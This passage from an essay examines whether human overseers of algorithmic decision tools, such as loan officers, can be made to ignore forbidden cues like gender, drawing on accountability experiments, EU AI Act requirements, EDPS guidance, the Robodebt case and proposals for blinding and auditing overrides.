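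The third reply is that people want a human to decide. Green cites research in which people thought decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. This is a good reason to let refused applicants put their case to someone who can change the decision, but it doesn't show that this person will ignore the applicant's gender. Appeals also put the burden on applicants, many of whom won't know that they can appeal or won't have the time.

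### Making people explain themselves

Some organisations hold overseers accountable for their decisions. Allegheny County, for example, requires them to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Having to explain a decision makes people put more thought into it, but doesn't always improve their judgment.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Each learned that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that the average grade was about 3.0. Some also learned facts that most people in a preliminary test had considered useless for the prediction, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Others received additional useful evidence. Half the students believed their answers were confidential, and the other half expected a recorded interview about how they had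 used the information.

The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0. A larger number means that students drew a stronger conclusion.

| What students knew | Confidential | Expected an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and useless details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and useful evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours and useful evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

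Useless details reduced the influence of study hours by 45% among students who expected no interview and by 82% among those who expected one. These accountable students tried hard to find meaning in every detail. One decided that playing sport showed energy, which would help Robert's grades, and another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. Each figure comes from only about 20 students, but a second task, judging whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave much the same result.

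Tetlock and Boettger point out that the students may have been reasonable. People don't usually mention irrelevant things, so a student could assume that the researchers included the tennis for a reason. A loan officer could make the same assumption about whatever appears on an application form.

The third row is more worrying when the forbidden cue predicts repayment. Accountable students made more use of extra evidence when it was informative, and gender may be informative to a loan officer. But nobody had told the students to ignore any evidence. An officer who expects to defend each decision to someone who knows the law would be unlikely to mention gender. The officer might try harder to ignore it, as jurors seem to when they deliberate, or might still use it and cite a lawful reason.

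### The requirements against the evidence

The table sets six common requirements beside the experiments that bear on them most directly.

| Requirement | Where it appears | What happened in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Loomis limits on using a score | A judge's order removed about half the weight of a wiretapped admission in Engel, Golder and Rahal's mock trial |
| Warning | Loomis; Article 14 | The Loomis warnings changed risk estimates but not bail decisions; Berendt and Preibusch's red marks on forbidden patterns improved loan decisions |
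| Explanation | Article 14 | Goyal and colleagues' participants rated a model that used gender less fair, but approved fewer women |
| Training | Article 26 | Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it in research that Green cites; a short bias test cut stereotypical choices by about 13 points in Wilson and colleagues' study |
| Authority to override | Articles 14 and 26 | Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals followed a fair system no more often than a biased one |
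| Accountability | Allegheny County's rules on overrides | Tetlock and Boettger's students used more information, both useful and useless |

Telling people which cue they must ignore seems to help. Articles 14 and 26 don't require a lender to tell its officers this, though it would take little effort.

An officer also has to want to follow the rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act's requirements largely correspond to the first three but include little about the fourth.

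The employer's incentives can undermine that fourth condition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but their targets were based on how many notices they issued, and many passed the demands on without a proper review. A bonus for repaid loans made Chan's participants more likely to avoid an explanation that could reveal the use of race and gender, so a lender that pays its officers this way is undermining its own ban.

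Overseers can also have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. Employment advisers in Poland could override a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### Relying less on self-restraint

The most direct alternative is to withhold the forbidden cue from the officer. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, includes an interface that masks sensitive data the reviewer doesn't strictly need. The masking is meant to protect privacy, but it would also blind the officer to the cue. In Axt and Lai's experiments, blinding eliminated bias. Blinding works less well if the file contains proxies for the cue, and it doesn't work at all for a judge who sees the defendant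 in court.

An officer who can't see gender also can't notice that the tool marks women down. A lender can solve this by hiding gender from the officers who make decisions and having someone outside those decisions see it and check the results. This is close to Berendt and Preibusch's advice to hide forbidden patterns from decision-makers and flag them for monitors.

The second person should look for patterns across many decisions. Suppose a blinded tool recommends refusing 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and officers who know the applicants' gender override it for 80 of the women and 40 of the men. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

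The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing all overrides, and auditing a sample of the decision logs, for example 10%. Both are necessary. A sample makes sense for reading files, which takes time, but a computer can count every override. If the lender in the example looked at only a tenth of its cases, it would expect 8 overrides for women and 4 for men, with a margin of error of 6.6 points.

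Such a pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. The gender-blind model that Coots and colleagues built overestimated women's risk, so officers with a similar tool might be correcting its mistakes using other information in the files. Giving officers applications that differ only in gender would help settle the question.

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm before anyone uses it, starting with a report on whether it is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can, by testing human oversight first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. Green found no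 policy that required such tests before adoption.

The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The EDPS similarly advises institutions not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

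This would move responsibility from the loan officer to the people who bought the tool, who are in a better position to fix it. But Green designed the process for governments, and a private lender doesn't answer to a council, so a financial regulator would have to take that role. The approval would also depend on tests that can give very different results, as Gaudeul's and Wilson's experiments did. People may also change how they use a tool as they get used to it, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, including by checking overrides for racial disparities.
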